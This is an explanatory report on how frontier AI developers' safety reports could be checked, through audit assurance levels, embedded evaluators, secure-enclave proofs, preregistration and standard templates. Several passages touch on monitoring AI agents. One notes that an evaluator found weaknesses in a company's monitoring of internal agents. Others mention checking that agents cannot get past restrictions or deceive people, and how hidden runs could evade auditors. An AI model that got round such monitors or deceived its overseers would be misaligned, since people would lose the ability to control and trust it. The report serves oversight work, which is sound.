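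Paul and Nandy's approach to vague legal standards may be more relevant to safety reports than the saving in time. The Act requires "appropriate" robustness without giving a number. They make the company state the level it originally claimed, how much decline it will tolerate, and a minimum taken from published work. The limit is the claimed level minus the tolerated decline, or the minimum if that is higher. The check stores every input with its source, so an auditor who thinks the company has tolerated too much decline can point to the exact number. The invented developer could document its 50% limit in the same way.

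These checks cover the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit decisions. The EU has postponed those rules from their original date of August 2026. The checks do not produce a Model Report for a general-purpose model, but a similar check could confirm that the version on sale is the version the developer tested, or flag a Model Report for revision when the developer gives the model a new tool.

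### Who could see the files

No developer or researcher appears to have published a safety report on an advanced model as a notebook, though there may be examples in little-known repositories or confidential filings to a regulator. Developers already have the logs, scoring code and calculations they needed to produce their figures, so the remaining step is to put these together and give them to someone outside the company.

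Developers have some good reasons to hesitate to release logs. A log of a successful cyberattack contains instructions for carrying it out, and a log from a biology test could be more dangerous. Publishing the questions also lets later models learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. Kirgis and colleagues think developers should still release logs by default, with sensitive details removed, and give full access only to approved independent evaluators.

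In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to publish everything needed to rerun a safety test, or show it to confidential reviewers if publication would create a material risk. If even confidential review is impossible, authors could still describe the test, but could not use it to claim that a model falls below a danger threshold.

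The proposal is about conference papers, but a regulator could apply the same principle to company reports. The hypothetical developer could keep its 40 attack transcripts off the internet and let an approved evaluator rescore them in a secure room. If the developer refused to show the transcripts to anyone, it could still report that the model solved 30% of the tasks, but the regulator would not accept that figure as a reason to release the model.

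## The case that outside checking matters more than format

An approved evaluator who rescored the invented developer's 40 transcripts in a secure room could confirm the scores but not that the developer had run only 40 tasks, because the developer chose the tasks, ran the test and picked the files. Some researchers therefore consider format secondary. Even a well-organised report is the developer's account of its own work, and they think readers should rely on it only if someone independent has looked for what is missing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that publishing more would not solve the problem, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret.

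### Correct files with runs missing

Suppose, as before, that the developer ran a second set of 40 tasks, on which the model solved 22, and reported only the first set.

The developer's machine-readable record would be valid, because 12 successes in 40 tasks is the true result for the first set. The notebook would also run without errors, because it counts whatever is in the log it is given. With both sets, the model solved 34 of 80 tasks, or 42.5%. The upper end of the Wilson interval is then about 53%, above the developer's limit of 50%, so the developer could not have released the model. An official who asked for more random samples would probably not discover the missing set, since the developer would draw them from the same log.

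The developer may not have meant to deceive anyone. Its staff might have dropped the second set because a server crashed halfway through, or because they decided the tasks were too easy. Those could be good reasons, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing that the second set exists.

Unreported runs can also make a lucky result much more likely. A model with an even chance of solving each task would have a true success rate exactly at the limit. It would pass if it solved no more than 13 of 40 tasks, which would happen about 2% of the time. If the developer ran the test ten times, with new tasks each time, and reported only the lowest score, the model would pass about 18% of the time, even though every log would be genuine.

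### What the public, the regulator and the auditor could see

Developers also openly leave things out, often for good reason. They want to keep hazardous details and descriptions of their safeguards from attackers, and trade secrets from competitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that the law can also restrict disclosure, because privacy rules cover some training data and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They expect developers to withhold more as criminals and governments misuse AI more often.

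A single document can't serve everyone under these conditions. STREAM already lets developers give hazardous details to an independent body instead of the public, and the EU Code gives the AI Office a nearly unredacted report. An auditor could go further and examine the systems themselves. For the invented test, access might be divided like this:

| | Public version | Regulator's version | Auditor's access |
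|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Their number, general type and difficulty | Full descriptions | The tasks, including any the developer dropped |
| **Runs** | Counts of successes, failures and refusals | The log behind the reported figures | Every log, including those of abandoned runs |
| **Safeguards** | What they should stop, and how often they failed in tests | How they work, and their known weaknesses | The working filters, to try to defeat them |
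| **Model** | Its name and version | Its differences from earlier versions | The model, with and without safeguards |

The auditor can also make the public version more trustworthy. A journalist who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it hides dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information from an evaluator's report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. This rule takes little effort to follow, and developers could adopt it for their own reports by letting an outsider who has read the full text comment on the redactions.

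### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against non-public information, and to judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. Audits can be brief or very thorough, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers decide how much confidence to place in the result.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can detect | What readers must still trust | Rough cost |
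|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Test one system from outside for a few weeks or months, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells the auditors | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Spend months testing with safeguards removed, repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff | Carelessness, and selective use of favourable results | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
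| **AAL-3** | Monitor all models, training and major decisions over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Verify everything continuously, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

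An AAL-1 auditor would probably not learn about the invented developer's second set of tasks, but she would run her own cyberattack tests and might find that the model did better than 30%. At AAL-2 she would repeat some of the developer's tests and talk to the engineers who ran them, so she would have a fair chance of hearing about the missing results. If those engineers had agreed to hide the results, she would probably need the powers of AAL-3 or AAL-4.

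Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. A million dollars is not much for a company that spends billions on AI, so a shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

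Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. For example, an auditor might establish that a public chatbot is well protected while staff use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. A finding can also stop being true when the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. They therefore want auditors to attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and to withdraw or downgrade the finding automatically if those change.

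At the higher levels, auditors would look for omissions by comparing public and private documents, sampling logs at random, and tracking the company's computing power. Unexplained computing use could reveal a hidden training run, but a 40-task test uses so little that auditors could easily miss it. A protected channel for whistleblowers would be more likely to uncover the invented developer's second set. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

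### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors usually have to know what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues propose placing independent evaluators inside a company, normally in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what employees doing comparable work have. An evaluator at the invented developer could search the testing software for other cyberattack runs even if nobody had told him there were any.

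They recommend starting with the risks of AI systems a company uses internally. Evaluators would verify that monitoring catches harmful actions by AI agents, that agents cannot get past their restrictions, and that models do not deceive people or cheat on tasks. Outsiders can't check much of this from a finished report, because it depends on how the company's systems work from day to day.

Two early trials had useful but limited results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they handed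 much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Outside checking takes up the company's staff time. It also risks exposing trade secrets that an evaluator comes across by accident, and the evaluator may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take off the premises and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These problems seem manageable, since nuclear plants and banks already accept on-site inspectors.

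Readers would still have to trust the evaluators to stay independent while working alongside the people they assess, and trust the company not to withhold the most awkward material. Charnock and colleagues would require the company to grant any request from an evaluator unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the board or, if that failed, to a government body.

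The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed including them in legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A legal duty would be much stronger than a promise, because a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement when their findings are inconvenient.

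### Proof that a test was run

Technical tools could remove some of the need for trust by proving that a particular test ran on a particular model. One method would work roughly like this:

1. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).
2. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look inside, and the evaluator loads the tasks.
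3. The model attempts the tasks, and the chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the resulting log.
4. A regulator checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the version on sale.

When a test runs in a secure enclave, the evaluator does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the tasks. The enclave's proof of the run would rule out a made-up log, which a notebook can't do, and the regulator would not have to rerun the test. Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who wrote the enclave's software.

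The method is still at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tried a version of it on Nvidia chips with software from OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. Full hardware verification comes at AAL-4, at a cost of several million dollars a year. At AAL-2, auditors would use a cheaper check, comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and public models. This would give strong evidence, but not proof, that the two are the same.

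The fingerprint in this example covers only the weights. A developer could test the model with one set of filters and sell it with another, so a complete proof would have to include the filters, the system prompt and the available tools. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the tasks were realistic or that the developer had tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

It also wouldn't stop a developer from running ten sealed tests and submitting only one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as many scientists do. If the invented developer had to register each test with the regulator in advance, the regulator would notice if a signed result arrived for only one of the two sets of tasks.

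### Who chooses the auditor

Outside checking loses much of its value if the developer can choose a lenient checker. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the company or by outside firms it selected. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes also test some models, but those institutes have mostly depended on developers' cooperation.

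Rif Saurous, who works for the respected evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they audit, because they want to be invited back. CalMatters reported the remark in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, an article on an expert panel that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers.

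Having the state assign auditors to AI companies looks like the best available way to make auditors more independent. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. Other industries have used a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's income to judge whether it depends too heavily on one client. That benchmark is hard to apply in AI because there are only a few frontier developers to audit. If officials assigned the work, an auditor would have less reason to please the company, although the state would need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

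### California and the UK

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

A year later, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to guide officials in carrying out the law and does not measure how well the law works. It defends the basic design, in which companies devise their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The group thinks this will help lawmakers, who might otherwise have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. But it concedes a good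 part of ARI's complaint by saying that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A third contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit the advice, but they show that it may be hard to find experts with no ties to the companies or their regulators.

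California has started to build the missing system for outside checking. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. On 18 November he published recommendations to make outside testing compulsory during training, development and deployment, which would require new legislation.

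Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

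On the same day as Newsom's announcement, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published their own proposals in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of legal powers to access models. AISI has considerable expertise but depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

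Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants the government to introduce the bill in the next parliamentary session and create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and tests, and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, give evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system after any material change. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. At present, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

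The government has expressed support for the general idea. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He has not yet said what would happen to a company that refused.

### Why auditors need standard records

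Supporters of standard formats can reply that auditors need them most. An auditor with a few weeks and a million files has to find the important ones quickly. If a company calls the same model by three names and keeps its abandoned tests in engineers' private folders, she may spend most of her time working out what happened. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI show how quickly the material can exceed what a small team can read.

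Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They say there are not yet any generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They want auditors to follow a standard process, automate it where possible, and document their work so that another auditor could repeat it. Their proposal for findings that lapse automatically also needs machine-readable records, because software can detect a change to a safety setting only if the setting is in a field it can read.

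Audit reports raise the same problems as developers' reports. A customer comparing two audited models needs to know whether both auditors examined the same risks and had similar access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit report state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Without such a structure, a short AAL-1 review could easily be mistaken for a thorough investigation.

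The case for outside checking is still right on the main point, since a standard record can't reveal a run that the developer left out. But a better record would make the omission easier to catch. The invented developer's ten fields have no place for other runs of the same test. If the schema added an `unreported_runs` field, the developer would have to declare the second set of tasks or enter a zero. An auditor could check that number against the history in the testing software and, if it was false, confront the company with a specific misstatement.

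## Do standard formats make reports more complete and easier to compare?

A field for unreported runs helps only if developers fill it in. Supporters of standard formats expect that they would, and published documents provide some evidence. Researchers have counted what developers leave out when they choose their own format, and since August 2025 the EU has required a common template for a related subject, training data.

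### What published test results leave out

The largest count comes from *Evaluation Cards*, which a coalition of researchers released in June 2026. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI testing and interviewed 12 people (the abstract says 10) who run tests, build AI products or work on policy. They then built a system that collects published scores and any documentation it can find for them. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

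The system records exactly what each score measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on only the advanced part of one version of that test. The system also checks the results for four kinds of problem, called signals.

| Signal | What it checks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducibility** | Whether the record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting |
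| **Completeness** | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in | The median benchmark had 10.7%, or three fields |
| **Provenance** | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | Only one party had reported on 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark |
| **Comparability** | Whether separate reports of the same measurement agree | Where several organisations had reported, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups |

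Readers can see the signals in two modes. The research mode lists the missing settings by name. The default summary mode replaces the list with a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

Basic settings were missing most often. About 94% of results lacked the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and about 96% lacked the maximum answer length. On the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings and outside testers gave 16.6% of them on average.

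Some of these gaps may come from how the system collects results. It had found a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the low median for completeness partly reflects which descriptions it could match. A developer may also have published the temperature in a system card that the ranking sites did not copy. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. In the invented test of 40 cyberattack tasks, two more successes would raise the rate by five percentage points.

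Most of these results also come from public benchmarks, whereas many of the tests in developers' safety reports use private tasks. The study is good evidence that people share scores without the information needed to interpret them. It did not compare developers who used a standard form with developers who didn't, so it cannot show that a form would help.

### 947 names for the sections of a model card

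Model cards show that a voluntary format can have patchy uptake and inconsistent contents. In 2024, five years after the format appeared, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that only 44.2% of models in that study had a card, and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. The larger count from 2025 found cards for about two-thirds of models. This suggests progress, although the two studies may have chosen their models differently.

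*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information on testing under 52. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture and performance measures, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests, often in little detail.

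The varied section names are a less serious problem than the missing safety tests, because a reader can usually tell that "How to use" and "Usage" mean the same thing.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, software searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, only mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available. Refusals were worth only 1 point per model, so they could not have ranked as the largest gap even if all the documentation had omitted them. The ranking of gaps therefore depends partly on the weights that the researchers chose.

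### System cards from five laboratories

Documents from the leading laboratories differ in emphasis as well as in headings. The table combines Mamirov and colleagues' description of five recent documents with scores from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The scores are for main models in May 2025, so four of the five scored models are older than those in the second column.

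| Developer | Emphasis of the recent document | Model scored by the Index | Risks | Safeguards | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude 4.5: alignment, AI agents, cyberattacks, the model's inner workings | Claude 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-5: outside attempts to break safeguards, biology, cyberattacks, deception | o3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
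| **Google** | Gemini 3: training data, architecture, sustainability, frontier safety | Gemini 2.5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| **Meta** | Llama 4: environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks, fine-tuning | Llama 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| **xAI** | Grok 4.1: refusals, resistance to attacks, dual-use risks | Grok 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 9 |

The questions on risks include whether the developer tested for them before release and whether it published the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. The questions on safeguards include whether the developer measured how well they work. None of the 13 companies in the Index published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards, so the highest score on safeguards was four out of five.

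Page counts can mislead, though they would be an easier way to compare the cards. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 120 pages, yet the company scored nothing on computing power or on the size and make-up of its training data, even though the scorers also searched its other public documents. Its much longer card from June 2026 spends about ten times as many pages on alignment as on cyberattacks, so a reader who cares mainly about cyberattacks can learn little from the total. Long documents can still contain more safety evidence. Mamirov and colleagues found OpenAI's safety sections the most extensive of the five and Anthropic's reporting the most detailed, and these two companies also have the best scores on risks and safeguards in the table. But a short document can also be informative, like the invented developer's ten-field record.

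Even scores based on content depend heavily on the scorer. Mamirov and colleagues place xAI among the best-documented developers, with about 80% of the available points. In the Index, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place. The two projects scored different models, asked different questions and searched in different ways, and xAI may have improved its documents in between. To judge whether xAI's reports are complete, a reader would first have to choose which questions they should answer.

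An audit that relies on one search can easily record a fact as missing when the developer has published it in an obscure place. For six companies that did not send in answers, Wan and colleagues had both their own team and an AI agent look for information. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 questions per company, and the team found more than the agent on an average of eight. Experts had to check the agent's results because some of the material only looked relevant.

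### When companies filled in a standard report

The Index's first two editions also come close to a before-and-after test. For the first, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. In 2024 they kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to answer them in a standard report, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounted for much of the improvement.

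This result counts in favour of standard reports, but several things changed at once. The companies had volunteered, and some of them were not in the first edition. The researchers also spent months discussing the answers with company staff. Such attention can matter: in the 2025 edition, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies saw their first results and responded. The 2024 standard report also consisted of the same 100 questions that the researchers then scored, so a company that filled it in was bound to score better.

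Some of the new answers were informative. Companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Several also stated that they had not used human labour to create training data, which readers could not have safely assumed if the companies had said nothing.

In 2025 the average score fell to about 41. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the researchers had made the questions harder, keeping only nine of the 100 unchanged and adding 55 new ones, so the lower average does not prove that companies had withdrawn information. Some clearly had, including AI21 Labs, which gave figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

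Whether a company prepared its own report explains only some of the changes in individual scores. Mistral and Anthropic stopped preparing their own reports, and Mistral then lost 37 points while Anthropic lost five. Meta continued to submit a report and still lost 29. The format stayed the same in 2025, so Meta's fall must have come from the harder questions, what the company chose to disclose, or both.

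### The EU's mandatory template for training data

The EU's public summaries of training data are the closest test of a mandatory format. Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish one, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must use the Commission's template. The template, a six-page Word file, asks for details of the developer and model, the sources of the data, and how the developer respected copyright restrictions and removed illegal content.

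Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Methodology*, 2026) turned the template into 242 questions. Some ask whether the developer has filled in a field, others whether the answer is clear, consistent or usable. The researchers gave each question a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important they judged it to be. Every summary gets one grade for transparency, meaning how well it provides the required information, and another for usefulness, meaning whether people can find it and act on it. The researchers assume that answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a high grade does not mean that anyone has checked the facts.

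An exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. The number grew quickly once the Commission could impose fines:

| Date | Summaries found | Models that appeared to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August 2026** | 39 | 20 |
| **Early December 2026** | 80 | 46 |

The template did not change between January and August, but the start of enforcement was approaching. This suggests that the prospect of a fine did more than the template to make developers publish. New models and better searching may explain part of the increase. The number of summaries doubled again by December, but so did the number of apparent gaps, and the share of models with a summary stayed at about two-thirds.

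Most of the summaries were mediocre. By December the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* list gives 46 of them a C or C+ for transparency and 27 a D+ or lower for usefulness. The best grades went to small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and all eight of Anthropic's also received a D+ for usefulness.

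Grades for developers who used the template differ widely between companies but often hardly at all within one company. This suggests that each company's disclosure policy affects the quality of the answers more than the template does. Copyright lawsuits are a likely reason, since Wan and colleagues say they discourage companies from being open about training data. A small developer that trains on openly licensed text risks much less by disclosing its data.

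AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes how developers filled in the fields without giving much information. Most named Common Crawl, a very large and changing collection of web pages, but not the version they had used. The template includes a question about which websites the developer's own software had copied, but none of the 39 summaries listed specific sites. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Some companies also left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, even though a publisher needs a crawler's name to block it.

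Developers could easily give the same kind of answer in a safety template. The invented developer could write that it "may exclude refusals where appropriate" when asked how it dealt with refusals. A question that required a count or a choice from a fixed list would be harder to evade.

The lab expects a lot from developers, and it interprets the vague answers as attempts to "box-tick". Some may instead reflect poor records or uncertainty about what the law requires. The AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and the template is supposed to protect trade secrets. But neither point easily excuses leaving out crawler names, which the template calls for, or the version of a public dataset.

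The template seems to have made comparison easier. In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future complained, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI and Google had given only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards. The completed templates give the size of the data in fixed bands and a yes or no for each type of source. A public dataset called *EU AI Act* already lists these answers in rows, so readers can compare developers. The template also specified which details to give, which is why the lab could list the missing ones so precisely.

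There is no official register of the summaries, so readers still have to find them first. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. Google used one document for a family of models, even where it had trained them differently. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 was the highest in the history of the Index, but the lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models. This shows how easily a company that is not secretive can look open in one audit and incomplete in another.

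### A comparison that could settle the question

These studies show that developers omit a good deal and that their documents are inconsistent. It is unclear from them whether a standard format makes reports more complete, because developers who adopted one also came under a new pressure at the same time. In the Index this was attention from researchers, and in the EU it was the threat of fines.

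An easy first step would be to grade old descriptions with the new questions. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 with a brief account of its training data and later published a summary using the template. The lab graded that summary C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. Applying the questions about content, but not those about layout, to both documents would show whether readers had learned more about the model. It could not separate the effect of the template from that of the fines.

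A proper test for safety reports would compare developers under the same legal duty, only some of whom used the template. The AI Office could choose half of them at random to start using it six months before the rest, and researchers could score each company's reports before and after the early start date. If the average score rose from 40 to 60 with the template and from 40 to 52 without it, the template could account for eight of the 20 points.

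There may be only about ten developers to study, but that could be enough to detect a large effect. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten developers get the template. If all five improved more than every developer without it, the chance of getting that result by luck would be 1 in 252. A smaller or less consistent effect would be much harder to detect.

The researchers should settle the questions before seeing any reports, give both groups the same help, and hide from the scorers which companies used the template. The questions should also cover important facts that the template does not ask for. Otherwise the researchers would repeat the problem with the 2024 Index and mainly measure whether companies had filled in the form. For example, the invented developer could score much better by filling in the ten fields without mentioning its second set of tasks.

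The facts outside the template would also show whether using it leads companies to leave other information out. If companies with the template reported more of the listed facts but fewer of the others, the template would have changed what they reported without making their reports more complete.

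## Do readers understand and use the reports?

A template can require a developer to report how many cyberattack tasks its model refused, such as 8 of 40, but the number helps only if readers notice it and understand why it matters. Researchers have watched people use AI documentation, mostly model cards and similar documents for small models. Three of the studies are from 2022 and 2023, before system cards ran to hundreds of pages, so they are better evidence about readers in general than about today's reports.

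### Watching people read model documentation

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues began their study *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) by interviewing ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The experts looked at an ordinary model card and a mock-up of an interactive one that let readers test the model on their own sentences and see how well it handled different kinds of text. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand a model card or know what to do with it.

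The researchers then built a working version and showed it to 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. In hour-long sessions, the analysts thought aloud while exploring the ordinary card and then the interactive one. The model sorted sentences into positive and negative, a much simpler task than any in a modern system card. Even so, almost half the analysts could not work out from the ordinary card what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for sorting text, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident in their answers.

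Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the ordinary card. However, they all saw the ordinary card first, and the researchers demonstrated the interactive card before the analysts tried it, so the comparison favoured the interactive card. Much of what the analysts liked, such as the clearer layout, simpler wording and warnings, was not interactive and could also be included in a PDF.

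The interactive card did much less to help people think about safety. It offered ready-made sentences about sensitive characteristics such as race and gender, but only four analysts said features like this could prompt discussion of ethical problems. One analyst did not see how to tell which uses were "unintended". Another pointed out that "bias" is a technical term in machine learning, so a reader might not realise that on the card it referred to discrimination.

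Hugging Face's *User Studies*, also from 2022, reported a less favourable response to interactive cards. Eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer, a policy manager and an executive assistant, commented on three formats. They found an existing Hugging Face card concise and readable. Most were overwhelmed by an interactive card made by Nazneen Rajani, who also worked on Crisan's study, and several suggested adding it to a basic card for more advanced readers. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the disagreement makes sense. Crisan's analysts used models in their work and had a researcher to guide them, whereas an executive assistant may have no reason to test a model.

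The eight also ranked the sections of a card. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second in reading order, and they found it the hardest to write.

Readers may also understand a document without knowing what it means for their own product. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) studied 17 designers, three researchers and three product managers, most of them from one large technology company. The participants received the documentation for a model that summarises text, with 20 examples of its output, and were asked to invent a feature for a social network whose users share articles they have not understood. They had little trouble reading the documentation, but only five said they understood the model well. They struggled with questions such as who tends to share the badly structured articles that the model handles poorly, and how much a bad summary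 would harm those users.

The six participants with the least experience of designing AI products did less checking than the others but were more confident. Five of the six skipped the step of looking through several examples, compared with two of the other 17. Three of the six said they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. In groups this small, a gap in confidence at least that wide would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only suggestive. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to judge a report by asking readers whether they understood it.

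The documentation did affect some choices. The researchers had added a list of possible harms, each next to the technical weakness that could cause it. Seven participants used the list to think of harms specific to their own designs, and participants often argued against using the model after reading it.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Interviews can show where readers get stuck, but showing that one format works better than another takes a controlled experiment. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. The public sample matched the US population by age, sex and race. Participants read about a supermarket checkout that identifies customers by their faces, or about a licence plate detector. Some had a full impact assessment report, and others had a short card that set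 out the system's benefits, risks and safeguards and linked to the full report. Each participant then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system, and repeated the task with a document about the other system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails than people with the full report.

This experiment is the best available evidence that a shorter document can help both specialists and the public. But participants were free to support or oppose either system, so there was no right answer, and someone could write a good email recommending a bad decision. The card also differed from the report in length, layout and other ways, so it is hard to know which difference helped. Both systems did one narrow job, so their risks were much easier to list than those of a general-purpose model.

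Bogucka and colleagues also describe a study by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which people without expertise found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A developer that wants to look trustworthy may therefore have a small incentive to publish a longer card, even if readers find it harder to understand.

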